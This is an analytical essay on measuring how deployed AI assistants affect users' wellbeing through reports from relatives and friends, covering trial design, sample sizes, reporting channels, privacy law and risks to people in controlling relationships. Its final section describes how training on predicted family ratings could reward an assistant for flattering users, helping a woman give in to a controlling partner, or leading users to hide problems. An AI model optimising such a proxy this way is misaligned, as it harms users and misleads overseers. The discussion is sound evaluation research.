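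The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The FDA's 2018 document gives 0.70 or more as an example of good agreement. A questionnaire could reach 0.70 and still measure change badly. For example, if scores three months apart correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the change in scores is (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.25.

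Agreement is a useful test only when the informants have seen the same things. Two people who live with Sam should give similar answers about late nights, and if they don't, the question is probably a poor one. Before collecting data, the developer should decide which pairs of informants ought to agree on which questions.

Two informants can agree and both be wrong, so the answers also need checking against evidence that neither the user nor the informants supplied. A sleep tracker could check answers about late nights, and recordings like those Vazire and Mehl made of students could check answers about laughing. To check answers about world-changing ideas, a clinician could interview users without seeing what anyone had answered.

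A simpler check compares groups that certainly differ. Parents of newborns should be up past 1 a.m. much more often than they were before the birth, and a questionnaire that doesn't detect this change is unlikely to detect an assistant's effect on sleep. The FDA advises against forming such groups by splitting people at the median or into quarters on another measure, because the cutoffs are arbitrary and the groups may not really differ.

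The questions must also mean the same thing to different people. *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* compared the two kinds of rating on 35 personality scales with data on 3,253 people. Most scales could rank people consistently across both kinds, but 28 of the 35 failed a stricter test of whether the scores themselves were comparable. Counting days should be less open to interpretation than rating a personality, but it may not solve the problem. A developer should therefore compare reports from partners of one version's users with reports from partners of the other version's users, not with reports from the users themselves or from colleagues.

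Culture can change what an answer means even when the translation is perfect. Someone who lives with six relatives may have plenty of company without seeing anyone from outside the household for two weeks, but the same answer would be worrying for someone who lives alone. Statistical tests can identify questions that people from different groups answer differently even when their lives are otherwise similar. The developer would have to interview informants in each country to find out why.

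## Running the study on a deployed assistant

With a tested questionnaire, a developer could run a randomised trial. The developer would give some users a new version of its assistant, leave the rest on the current one, and ask people close to both groups the same questions over several months. The trial would have to be large, because the effects on wellbeing that researchers have measured so far are small. Even a large trial would miss rare disasters, so the developer would need other methods to detect them.

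### The closest precedents

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial with most of the features this kind of study needs. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly gave each person one of five versions. Some versions behaved like a friend, joking and claiming to have feelings, and others were formal and distant. The researchers controlled how friend-like each version was with a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait by a chosen amount. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates.

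After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same month, users became sadder when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the friendlier versions. An A/B test lasting a few days would have shown the early gap in ratings but missed both later changes.

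The friendlier and colder versions did not have discernibly different effects on emotional health. But people who had discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who left Facebook in Allcott and colleagues' experiment improved by about the same amount, so it is reasonable to plan for an effect of this size.

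The participants supplied all the health data themselves, and nobody asked the people they lived with whether the participants had changed. To check self-reports of attachment, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did.

Published proposals for long-term evaluation also rely mainly on users. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that developers who check individual replies can miss harms that build up over repeated use, and that an assessment has to specify the adverse outcome it is meant to detect. *Position* (2026) recommends inviting users to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later, and rerunning the same test scenarios after each model update. It suggests established self-report questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A developer could add informants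 to either plan without changing much else.

### Six steps

1. Recruit users, ask each of them to name three people in different roles, and invite those people to take part. Publish the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting any data. OpenAI and MIT registered their questions and hypotheses in advance for their joint trial, and paid participants $100 each, according to Phang and colleagues.
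2. Collect a first round of answers from users and informants while everyone is still using the current version.
3. Randomly move half of the users to the new version. Give people who live together the same one, or a wife who uses the assistant herself may notice that her husband's behaves differently.
4. Keep the name and appearance of the two versions identical, and don't tell informants which one the user has.
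5. Send the same informants the same questions after one, three and six months, even if the user has stopped using the assistant.
6. In the last round, ask informants to guess which version the user had and to explain their guess. Then compare the two groups.

The order of the second and third steps matters. Fang and colleagues didn't measure emotional dependence and problematic use until participants had been chatting for a week. If one kind of chatbot had made people dependent within that week, the analysis would have treated the dependence as part of their starting point.

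With two versions, about half of the informants' guesses will be right by chance. If 65% are right, the blinding may have failed, or the new version may have changed users so visibly that informants could tell. An informant who writes "he complained that it had stopped praising him" has learned about the version, while one who writes "he has been so much angrier" may be describing the effect the trial was meant to find.

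A developer testing a setting such as warmth should include a middle level. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions and weaker with the friendliest, so comparing only the two extremes would have missed the level of most concern. But each extra level requires another full group of users.

This design measures the difference between two versions, both of which could be harmful. Finding out whether people would be better off without an assistant requires a group that doesn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days with people who played word games instead, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Participants in both groups did their daily task 6.6 days a week on average, so such a comparison is practical for a few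 weeks. However, informants who live with participants would usually know which group they were in.

### What the trial would estimate

After six months, the main result would be the difference between informants' average answers about everyone given the new version and about everyone who kept the old one. Both averages have to include users who lost interest after a week. If the developer counted only people who kept using the assistant, it would be comparing people who liked one version with people who liked the other, and random assignment would no longer make the groups alike.

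The example questionnaire has no total score, so the developer would have to choose one main question. A good candidate is the number of days in the past 14 on which the user spent time in person with someone from outside the household. If the answers have a standard deviation of four days (an invented figure), a fall of 0.06 standard deviations is about a quarter of a day per fortnight, or one day every eight weeks. A wife would not notice a change that small in her husband, but across ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users it would add up to more than 200 million fewer such days every fortnight.

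Testing all ten questions separately at the usual 5% threshold would be a mistake, because ten unrelated tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing only two main questions, each at 2.5%, would keep the risk at about 5% but require about 21% more users than testing at 5%.

### How many users

A standard trial accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and has an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of users needed in each is:

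*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations, and 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For an effect of 0.06, *n* is 15.7 ÷ 0.0036, or about 4,360.

That number of users is enough only if the ratings are perfectly reliable. Informants make errors, so the number has to be divided by the reliability of their ratings. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, three informants whose ratings correlate at .3 have a combined reliability of .56.

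| Measurement | Reliability | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 4,360 |
| Three informants per user | 0.56 | 7,750 |
| One informant per user | 0.30 | 14,500 |

Some users won't have informants who keep answering. In the PEACH trial, only 62% of the people who filled in the second questionnaire had an observer who rated them more than once. At that rate, a developer would have to enrol about 12,500 users per group to end up with 7,750 with repeat ratings.

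The first round of answers can reduce these numbers a lot. Some informants are harsh and some are generous, and most of them stay that way. If the analysis adjusts for each user's first score, it removes much of that lasting difference, along with lasting differences between the users themselves. When first and last scores correlate *r*, the required number shrinks to (1 − *r*²) of what it was:

| Correlation between first and last scores | Users per group with three informants | Users to enrol per group if 62% yield informants |
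|---|---|---|
| First scores not used | 7,750 | 12,500 |
| 0.5 | 5,800 | 9,400 |
| 0.7 | 3,950 | 6,400 |
| 0.8 | 2,800 | 4,500 |

Two trials suggest that users' own answers are very stable over a month. In Fang and colleagues' regressions, the coefficient linking first scores to final ones was 0.88 for loneliness and 0.87 for socialising, which implies correlations of about that size if the scores were equally spread out both times. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest stability. About 900 people finished in each of their two conversation groups, and a plain comparison of groups that size would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Theirs was 0.05, which a plain comparison would need more than three times as many people to match. Most of the gain probably came from adjusting for first scores. Informants' ratings over six months will be less stable, so a correlation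 of 0.7 is a more cautious assumption.

Subtracting the first score from the last works less well than the adjustment. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, subtraction requires 18% more users, and when the correlation is below 0.5, it is worse than ignoring the first score.

The last of the three follow-up rounds should provide the main result, because informants are most useful for harms that develop slowly, and averaging the rounds can make such harms harder to detect. Suppose all the rounds correlate 0.7 with one another. If the harm is constant at 0.06, a trial that averages the follow-ups would need only 2,400 users per group to detect it. But if the harm grows from 0.02 in the first follow-up to 0.04 in the second and 0.06 in the third, the average is 0.04, and the trial would need 5,400 users per group, compared with 3,950 if it used only the last round.

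### People who leave the study

Long studies of chatbot users lose many participants. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of theirs for four weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 76% of 110 AI companion users stayed through four weekly sessions. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) answered a second survey after about a year.

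If 70% of users stay for six months, each group needs about 9,100 users at the start instead of the 6,400 in the table. The 62% from PEACH doesn't account for this loss, because it describes only people who had stayed in the trial. At $100 each, the 18,200 users in the two groups would cost about $1.8 million before the developer paid any informants. A large developer could afford that, but most university researchers probably couldn't.

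Other users stay in the study but stop using the assistant. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who returned no longer used chatbots. If a quarter of a trial's users quit early enough for the assistant to have no effect on them, the average effect falls by a quarter and the trial needs 1.8 times as many people, or about 16,200 per group. Dropping those users from the analysis would require fewer people but make the comparison unreliable, because the users who quit a version that annoys people may differ from those who quit a version that flatters them.

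The Character.AI study accounted for dropouts with a Heckman correction, which estimates who was likely to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why people left are sound. A developer can also check its own logs to see whether the users who stopped answering had been using the assistant unusually heavily. It should compare dropout rates between the two groups as well. If informants stop answering for 30% of the old version's users and 36% of the new version's, the developer should find out why before trusting either average.

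### Comparing informants' answers with the other measures

Adjusting for how much people use an assistant can hide a real effect or create a false one if the treatment itself changes usage. Fang and colleagues' main comparisons adjusted for how long people chatted each day, but the kind of chatbot affected that time, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Some of the differences they reported may not be reliable, and Li and colleagues say that an updated report of the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

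The main comparison should therefore ignore hours of use. The developer can then examine self-reports, usage and transcripts separately to work out what a difference in informants' answers means:

| Informants' answers | Users' own answers | Logs and transcripts | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse with the new version | Also worse | More late-night use | Whether lost sleep explains the rest |
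| Worse | No different | More hours | Whether users have missed a change or informants resent the hours |
| Worse | Better | More talk of grand plans | Whether users have lost insight, through interviews with clinicians |
| No different | Worse | More signs of distress | Whether users are hiding their feelings at home |

Having clinicians interview a few hundred randomly chosen users at six months would also show whether asking informants is worthwhile. The developer could try to predict the clinicians' findings from users' first-month answers, usage and transcripts, then add informants' first-month answers. If the predictions barely improved, the developer could stop asking informants and spend the money elsewhere.

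### When to delay a release

Before the trial begins, the developer should write down a figure for how much harm it would tolerate. In April 2025 OpenAI gave favourable A/B results more weight than its testers' doubts, and a company that chose its threshold after seeing relatives' answers could dismiss them just as easily.

Suppose the limit is 0.06 standard deviations. A trial large enough to detect an effect of that size would estimate the difference to within about 0.04 either way:

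| Estimated difference (negative is worse) | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 | Keep the old version and look for the cause |
| −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 | Extend the trial before giving more people the new version |
| −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 | Release |

A developer in a hurry would misread the middle row. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the company could truthfully say it had found no significant harm, but the interval still includes harm greater than the limit.

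Six months is longer than many models stay current, and no company will hold back every model that long. A company could instead release the new version to most people and keep a small random group on the old one. It would use informants' answers to decide whether to withdraw or change the version already in use. A developer could also test a setting that carries over from one model to the next, such as how warm the assistant is by default. This seems the most promising use of the method, because the results would still be useful after the next update.

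The one-month round could serve as an early warning. But each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive, so the developer should stop early only for a very clear result. Drug trials often require a *p*-value below 0.001 to stop early.

### Why rare harms need another method

A trial with usable data from 3,950 users per group is too small to show much about psychosis or suicide. If a new version doubled the six-month rate of a serious harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, we would expect about four cases in one group and eight in the other, a difference that could easily occur by chance. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 23,500 users per group. Yet among 900 million users, the same increase would mean 900,000 more people experiencing the harm over six months.

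A sample of 23,500 users per group is large enough only if informants never make mistakes. If they notice 60% of real cases and wrongly report 1% of healthy users, false alarms outnumber real cases in both groups, and the study needs about 486,000 users per group. For rare harms, it is more efficient to start with known cases.

#### A standing reporting channel

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel through which people can report bad experiences with a particular AI system. Whoever runs it would look for patterns in the reports and act on them, for example by returning to an earlier model. Dai and colleagues say that users' friends and family could also file reports, and give the example of someone writing that the model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

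One of their models is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, whose analysts look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, and later analysis of the reports suggested that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a US database of complaints about banks. Its administrators pass each complaint to the bank concerned, and customers get replies, but the system isn't built to look for wider problems.

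A rise in reports after an update may be due to chance or publicity. Suppose a channel receives an average of 20 reports of delusions a week, and then 35 in the week after an update. Chance alone would produce 35 or more in about one week in 670. But a developer tracking 20 kinds of harm makes 1,040 weekly checks a year, so it should expect one or two such jumps even if nothing has changed. Dai and colleagues point to sequential tests, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm when someone keeps checking as data arrive. These tests don't correct for publicity, and a television programme about chatbot delusions could also raise the count from 20 to 35.

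Random assignment would keep publicity from biasing the comparison, because a television programme would increase reports from both groups. A developer with 900 million users could give a random 1% the new version and compare them with another random 1% who keep the old one. If the true rates of harm were 0.2% and 0.1%, there would be about 18,000 cases in the first group and 9,000 in the second. The developer would need only about 68 reports in total, or one for every 400 cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

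Comparing how often families report harm from different versions of an assistant is the strongest use of their reports for rare harms, and it doesn't require recruiting informants. However, the developer must know which version each affected person used. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched public reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available on the day of posting. Dates can't separate two versions that are running at once, and a company can change the model on its servers without updating the app, so the developer would have to match each report to an account. It would also have to assume that when harm occurs, families are equally likely to report it whichever version the person used.

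Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know about a reporting channel, or may try to manipulate it. A developer that runs its own channel can also ignore the results. An outside body could publish them, but it wouldn't know which users had which version of the assistant unless the developer told it.

#### Following up flagged users

A developer could instead wait for its software to flag a conversation, then send a questionnaire to someone the user had named earlier. This would focus the study on people likely to be in trouble. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 12,800 people would include only about nine such users a week. If 1% of all ChatGPT users had named an informant, and flagged users were as likely as others to have done so, about 6,300 flagged users a week would have an informant.

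Answers from family and friends could explain what transcripts leave unclear, such as whether a man who writes about a secret mission is ill or writing a novel. They are less suitable for comparing versions of the assistant. Suppose two versions have the same number of users. Software flags 100 users of the old version, of whom 20 are ill, and 200 users of the new version, of whom 30 are ill. The share of flagged users who are ill has fallen from 20% to 15%, although ten more of them are ill. The developer should divide the number of flagged users who are ill by the total number of users of each version.

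It should also send the questionnaire to informants of some randomly chosen users whom the software didn't flag. Their answers would show how many cases the software misses, including people like the man with the business plan, whose chats look ordinary. Because informants from both groups receive the questionnaire, getting one doesn't tell an informant that something is wrong.

#### Case-control studies

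In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have already suffered the harm, such as patients admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis. They compare these patients' past use of an assistant with that of similar people who didn't fall ill. If 30% of the comparison group had been heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis, 46% of the patients would have been heavy users. A study could detect that difference with about 140 people in each group.

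The small numbers are attractive, but the method can easily give misleading results because early mania can itself increase chatbot use. A patient's family will also have searched their memories for an explanation, which a healthy person's family has had no reason to do. Researchers should measure use from logs and count only use before the first symptoms. Relatives could help date those symptoms, which they did more often than users did in the Human Line Project's accounts.

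Hospitals could run such a study without a developer's permission, though they would need patients to share their logs. This kind of study is probably best for harms that leave a medical record. A reporting channel is better for harms that nobody has thought to look for. Morrin and colleagues similarly want surveillance that can relate harms to the release of new models and updates.

### Could Trusted Contact recruit informants?

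OpenAI already asks some users to name a person close to them. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on May 7 that OpenAI was starting to roll out a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in, with no details of the chat.

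Information goes only from OpenAI to the trusted contact. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks contacts to check in, listen and help the user find support. It describes no way for contacts to rate how the user has been or to tell OpenAI that they are worried.

Parts of the system would suit an informant study well. OpenAI can send invitations by email, text message or WhatsApp, contacts don't need a ChatGPT account, and they have to agree before anything happens. But the people already enrolled as contacts would make poor informants for a trial:

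- Each account can have only one contact, and with one informant per user a trial needs nearly twice as many users as with three.
- The users who sign up are unlikely to be typical. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user during sign-up, and that the reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never been alerted to it. OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to enrol.
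- Alerts could distort the ratings. If a new version led more users to talk about suicide, their contacts would receive more alerts, and might then rate the users as worse because of the alert. They might also visit more often, which could make the users better.

OpenAI would do better to copy the invitation process for a separate study that lets each user name up to three people and sends no alerts. It would also need new permission to send a questionnaire to existing contacts who don't have an account, because it promises them in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that it will use their details only to run the feature and keep it secure.

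## Consent, privacy and conflicts between users and those close to them

Getting the contact's permission would solve only part of the problem. A wife who tells a company about her husband's temper reveals something about his health and home life, about herself, and about anyone he shouted at. Some users would be in danger if the wrong person answered questions about them. Others may be changing in ways that are good for them but that their families don't like.

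### Whose consent a developer needs

UK law has detailed rules about personal information supplied by someone else. *Processing of special categories of personal data*, an article of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans organisations from using data about a person's health, religious beliefs or sex life unless an exception applies, such as that person's explicit consent. Reports of a user's sleeplessness and strange beliefs could well count as health data, and a wife can't give explicit consent for her husband.

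The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *What are the conditions for processing?* that explicit consent requires a clear statement, separate from any other consent, and that people must have a real choice and be able to withdraw at any time. A developer therefore couldn't obtain this consent through its general terms of use.

Another exception covers scientific research. The ICO gives the example of a hospital that relies on it to keep the data of patients who drop out of a trial. It would also help an informant study avoid bias from dropouts. But the research must be rigorous and in the public interest, and outside approved medical research, nobody may use the data to take action about the individuals concerned. If a wife reported that her husband hadn't slept for days, a company relying on this exception could include her answer in an average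 but couldn't contact him because of it. To follow up individual users, the company would need their explicit consent.

Secret reporting is difficult under these rules. *Rights of the data subject*, another part of the UK GDPR, normally requires an organisation that obtains people's data from someone else to tell them so, and to name the source, within a month. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU law on which the UK's is based, has the same time limit. The details may change, because the ICO is reviewing its guidance and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on the amendments they will seek.

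Informants must also consent, because they supply information about themselves, such as their mood and their opinion of AI. They should be able to stop at any time, as OpenAI's trusted contacts can.

People mentioned in passing are harder to deal with, because they may never hear of the study. Under the US federal rules on research, which mainly cover federally funded work, a person can become a research subject without meeting a researcher. The University of Pittsburgh advises its researchers that collecting private information about a participant's relatives may require the relatives' written consent, and an ethics board decides whether it does. NHRPAC's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), advice from a US government committee, suggests that boards consider how much information researchers collect about the person, how sensitive it is,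 whether they can record it without identifying anyone, and whether treating that person as a subject would affect the original participant.

Virginia Commonwealth University had to stop research on people for nearly a year after a father opened a questionnaire addressed to his college-age daughter and found sensitive questions about himself. The example questionnaire for Sam and Alex mostly avoids collecting information about third parties. "Sam spoke angrily to someone on four days" identifies nobody else, but a comment box might produce "Sam shouted at his brother Tom about Tom's drinking". Leaving out the box would protect people like Tom, but the developer would lose the unexpected details that made the Human Line Project's accounts useful.

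A later US committee, SACHRP, went further in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), which advises ethics boards to consider risks to people who aren't research subjects, including participants' relatives, when those risks are greater than the ordinary risks of daily life.

#### Minors

When the user is a minor, the parent who gives permission may also be the informant. US research rules usually require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. But a 15-year-old who has asked an assistant whether he might be gay could find it hard to refuse without making his parents suspicious.

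A developer could ask teenagers for consent first, in private, and then leave out some willing families at random, so that parents whose family was left out would not know whether their child had refused. This requires recruiting more families than necessary, and the teenagers with most to hide will still be missing from the study. It also can't protect teenagers whose parents read their messages.

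### Controlling partners

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that wears down a person's freedom. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes it as a central form of intimate partner violence, which affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner. The paper also reports that survivors now talk to chatbots about such situations. If a controlling man became his wife's informant, he would learn that she used an assistant and have a regular excuse to question her about it. He could also threaten to report that she was unstable.

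Researchers who study violence take precautions against this. WHO's *Putting women first* advises them to interview people only in private, avoid presenting the study as one about violence, and question only one woman per household. The DHS Program's *Ethical and Safety Guidelines for Implementing the DHS Domestic Violence Module*, written for national household surveys, also require that only one woman per household be questioned, and they require extra precautions when a survey asks men the questions too.

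An informant study sends both members of a couple the same questions, so each partner knows exactly what the other has been asked and can demand to see the answers.

The simplest safeguard is to let users leave any role blank, including "someone you live with", without giving a reason. But a partner is often the only person who can report late nights, and users with something to hide will also skip that role. The developer should publish how many users in each group left it blank.

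Withdrawing from the study also has to be safe. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) warns that people who monitor their partners often have access to shared accounts and even their partners' phones. A message confirming that a user has withdrawn could therefore put her in danger. With her agreement, the developer could keep sending her partner the questionnaire and discard his answers. This would mislead him, and an ethics board might not allow it.

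The user may also be the controlling person in the relationship. Suppose a woman's violent husband uses the assistant and was angry on 12 of the past 14 days. She is at risk if she reports this and he finds out, so she may report two days instead, and the developer would then record him as calm.

### What users and informants could learn about each other

Vazire and Mehl promised students that they would never see their informants' ratings. A company in the UK couldn't make that promise unconditionally, because people have a right to ask for data about themselves. The ICO's *Exemptions*, updated in December 2025, explains that an organisation can usually withhold information that would identify someone else, unless that person consents or disclosure is reasonable without consent. The organisation has to weigh any duty of confidentiality, the behaviour of the people involved and the likely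 effects of disclosure.

Removing an informant's name won't always hide their identity. The ICO gives the example of a man who complained about a noisy neighbour and would recognise the neighbour in the file even with the name removed. Similarly, a husband who named only his wife as an informant would know who had answered.

A developer could delete the information linking answers to people as soon as the last round ends, but it could then no longer follow up on a worrying case or add a survey a year later. It would still have to keep the link until the last round to match each informant's answers across rounds. During those months, informants who fear exposure may give kinder answers than they otherwise would.

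Informants could also learn something the user wanted to keep private. An invitation from Replika, which sells AI companions, could be much more embarrassing than one from OpenAI, which reveals little because so many people use ChatGPT. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, about a third of whom reported negative consequences, including shame. A 32-year-old man said he wouldn't feel comfortable telling his family and friends about his Replika because "they would think I am crazy".

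A university could run the study under a neutral title and give the developer only group averages. Users could also approve the wording of the invitation before anyone receives it. But informants can't give informed consent without some idea of what the study is for, and a curious mother may guess from this that her child uses a chatbot. Users who hide their chatbot use will often refuse to take part, so the sample would consist mostly of people whose families already know.

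Asking informants in the final round to guess which version the user had would reveal that the user has an assistant. The developer should ask only informants who, according to the user, already know about the assistant. It would then have no direct check on blinding among the others, though people who don't know about the assistant are unlikely to know which version the user had.

### People who stop confiding

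Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT to keep everything private before she confided in it. Users like her may say less if they think the company is also talking to their parents, even if it never shares their messages.

Some users already limit what they tell AI companions. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one participant worried about people being "outed", and participants who felt watched by the company felt limited in what they could safely share. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), one user compared companies' stored memories to surveillance at home, and another deleted an account after a policy change on how chats could be used. Neither study involved informants, but such users would probably not become less cautious if their relatives were also asked to report on them.

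OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.35 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. If publicity about reports from relatives led only 2% of these people to hide such thoughts from ChatGPT, about 27,000 people a week would miss the helplines and encouragement to seek help that it offers. The transcripts would also contain fewer signs of distress, which a developer could mistake for an improvement.

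The obvious safeguard is to tell users plainly that informants will never see their chats and that the company won't send informants alerts as part of the study. A developer can also test whether users believe this by recruiting people who are willing to name informants, contacting the informants of a random half, and comparing how often people in each half discuss their feelings. This makes the study much more expensive, because the users whose informants aren't contacted add nothing to the main comparison. The test also couldn't detect whether users were avoiding the subject of suicide, because a group of 4,000 would include only about six users a week with explicit indicators.

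### When the user is better off and the family disagrees

The objection that is hardest to answer is that informants have interests of their own. Suppose a woman talks to an assistant about her marriage, decides that her husband treats her badly, and starts preparing to leave. He could answer every question truthfully, and his answers might look just like those about a user who is becoming ill:

| What the informant reports | If she is leaving a bad marriage | If she is losing touch with reality |
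|---|---|---|
| Up past 1 a.m. | She makes plans while he is asleep | She is working on a theory and hardly sleeps |
| Speaks angrily | She refuses demands she used to accept | She is furious with anyone who doubts her |
| Cancels plans | She avoids his relatives | She has no time for her friends |
| Getting on "much worse" | He misses how she used to behave | He can see that she is ill |

The same could happen to someone who leaves a strict religion. His parents might sincerely believe that he has ruined his life and correctly report that he no longer comes to family dinners.

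Random assignment and blinding can deal with informants who dislike AI, but if a new version helps more people leave bad marriages, accurate reports from their husbands will still count against it.

Posts by people with AI companions suggest how far users and their families might disagree. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, had language models classify 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI. The models classified 25.4% as showing clear overall benefits and 3.0% as showing overall harm. Many users hid the relationship from family and friends. One wrote that it hurt that the person they felt closest to was "not acceptable to the world around me". Another said they had read accounts in the community of AI companions helping people escape abuse.

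These posts are weak evidence that the relationships are good for people. Someone whose AI companion had made them miserable is less likely to post in a supportive community, and the claim about abuse is second-hand. The posts are better evidence of stigma, which would make a family's disapproval a poor measure of harm. But one woman wrote that her husband welcomed her relationship with an AI because he could see her changing for the better.

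A woman of 50 interviewed by Manoli and colleagues said that her Replika had given her the attentiveness missing from her long-term relationship, and had helped with her self-respect and her anxiety around people. But when it wrote that it wanted a week or two away from her, she was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her. Depending on what her partner saw, they might have accurately reported that she had become more confident or that she was in tears over an app.

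The seriousness of this objection depends on how the developer uses the reports. Suppose a new version leads one extra user in 1,000 to leave a marriage or a religion, and informants rate those users two standard deviations worse. The average rating falls by only 0.002 standard deviations, far below the limit of 0.06 suggested earlier. A public reporting channel is far more vulnerable. About 68 reports could be enough to detect a doubling of a rare harm, so a few dozen angry families or one well-organised church could make a helpful version look dangerous.

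Smaller changes could also affect a trial's average if they were common. If an assistant taught thousands of users to say no to their relatives, they might argue more often, and those arguments would all be counted as harm on a questionnaire about angry days.

#### Disagreement as a reason to ask questions

One reply is that a developer doesn't have to believe the informant. A disagreement can be a reason to find out more without settling who is right. A clinician could speak to the user alone, and the developer could compare the husband's answers with those of a friend outside the marriage. If the friend reports that she is sleeping well and seeing more people, his account looks less worrying. This seems right as far as it goes, but it fails in several situations:

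- The user's own view can't always decide the matter. A woman who has left a cult and a man with a delusion may both say that they finally see clearly. A clinician can often recognise the delusion, but has no special knowledge of whether a divorce was wise.
- The inquiry can do harm. A woman who is secretly planning to leave doesn't want a company calling because her husband has noticed a change.
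- The friend may come from the same church as the parents. In a close community, three informants can share a single point of view.
- The developer eventually has to release the new version or hold it back, and either choice favours one side. It also has a commercial reason to believe the user, who is its customer.

Asking users at the start which changes they would consider harmful helps a little. But a devout man might well list losing his faith as harmful, then be glad a year later that he lost it.

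A developer can at least choose questions whose answers mean much the same whether the user or the informant is right about their conflict. For example, several nights without sleep are bad for someone leaving a marriage and for someone with a delusion. Time with other people is a better measure than time with relatives, because someone who leaves a religion may eventually make new friends, although six months may be too soon for that to show. These questions are fairer to users, but they tell the developer less about damage to particular relationships, one of the main things informants know about.

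### If families' approval became a training target

A company that found informants' ratings useful might be tempted to train its assistant to improve them. The ratings arrive months late and cover few users, so the company would probably train a second model to predict them from conversations and use the predictions as a reward signal. This could produce an assistant that pleases users' families, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed to one that flattered users.

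*Same violence, different answer* describes a hypothetical case in which a woman's partner wants to see her location at all times. She asks an assistant to draft a letter apologising for refusing and promising to leave her location on. If she sends it, the arguments may stop, and her partner may report that she has been calmer and easier to live with. Training on his ratings would reward the assistant for helping her give in. An assistant that asked whether she felt safe might get a worse rating, because she might start to resist.

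Training on informants' reports could also make harm harder for them to see. Suppose 100 users have a serious problem and their informants notice 60% of cases. One change to the assistant resolves the problem for 20 users, so informants notice 48 cases (60% of 80). Another change helps nobody but leads users to hide more, for example by chatting at work instead of at the dinner table, so informants notice only 40 of the 100 cases. Training would favour the second change, even if the assistant had no plan to deceive families.

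Rewarding the assistant for users' ratings as well wouldn't fix this. A contented user with an unsuspecting family would score very well.

Alternatively, the company can keep informants' answers out of training and use them only for audit, to decide whether to release or withdraw a version. If the answers reveal a problem, engineers have to look for its cause in the transcripts and fix it without training on the answers. This is slower, and they may not find the cause, but nothing in training directly teaches the assistant to influence what informants see.

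UK law gives some support to keeping audit answers separate from training data. A company that collects data for one purpose generally has to tell people before using it for another, so it couldn't quietly train on the answers. An outside body could make this harder still by holding the individual answers and giving the developer only averages, but it would then need the developer's logs to compare the answers with usage.

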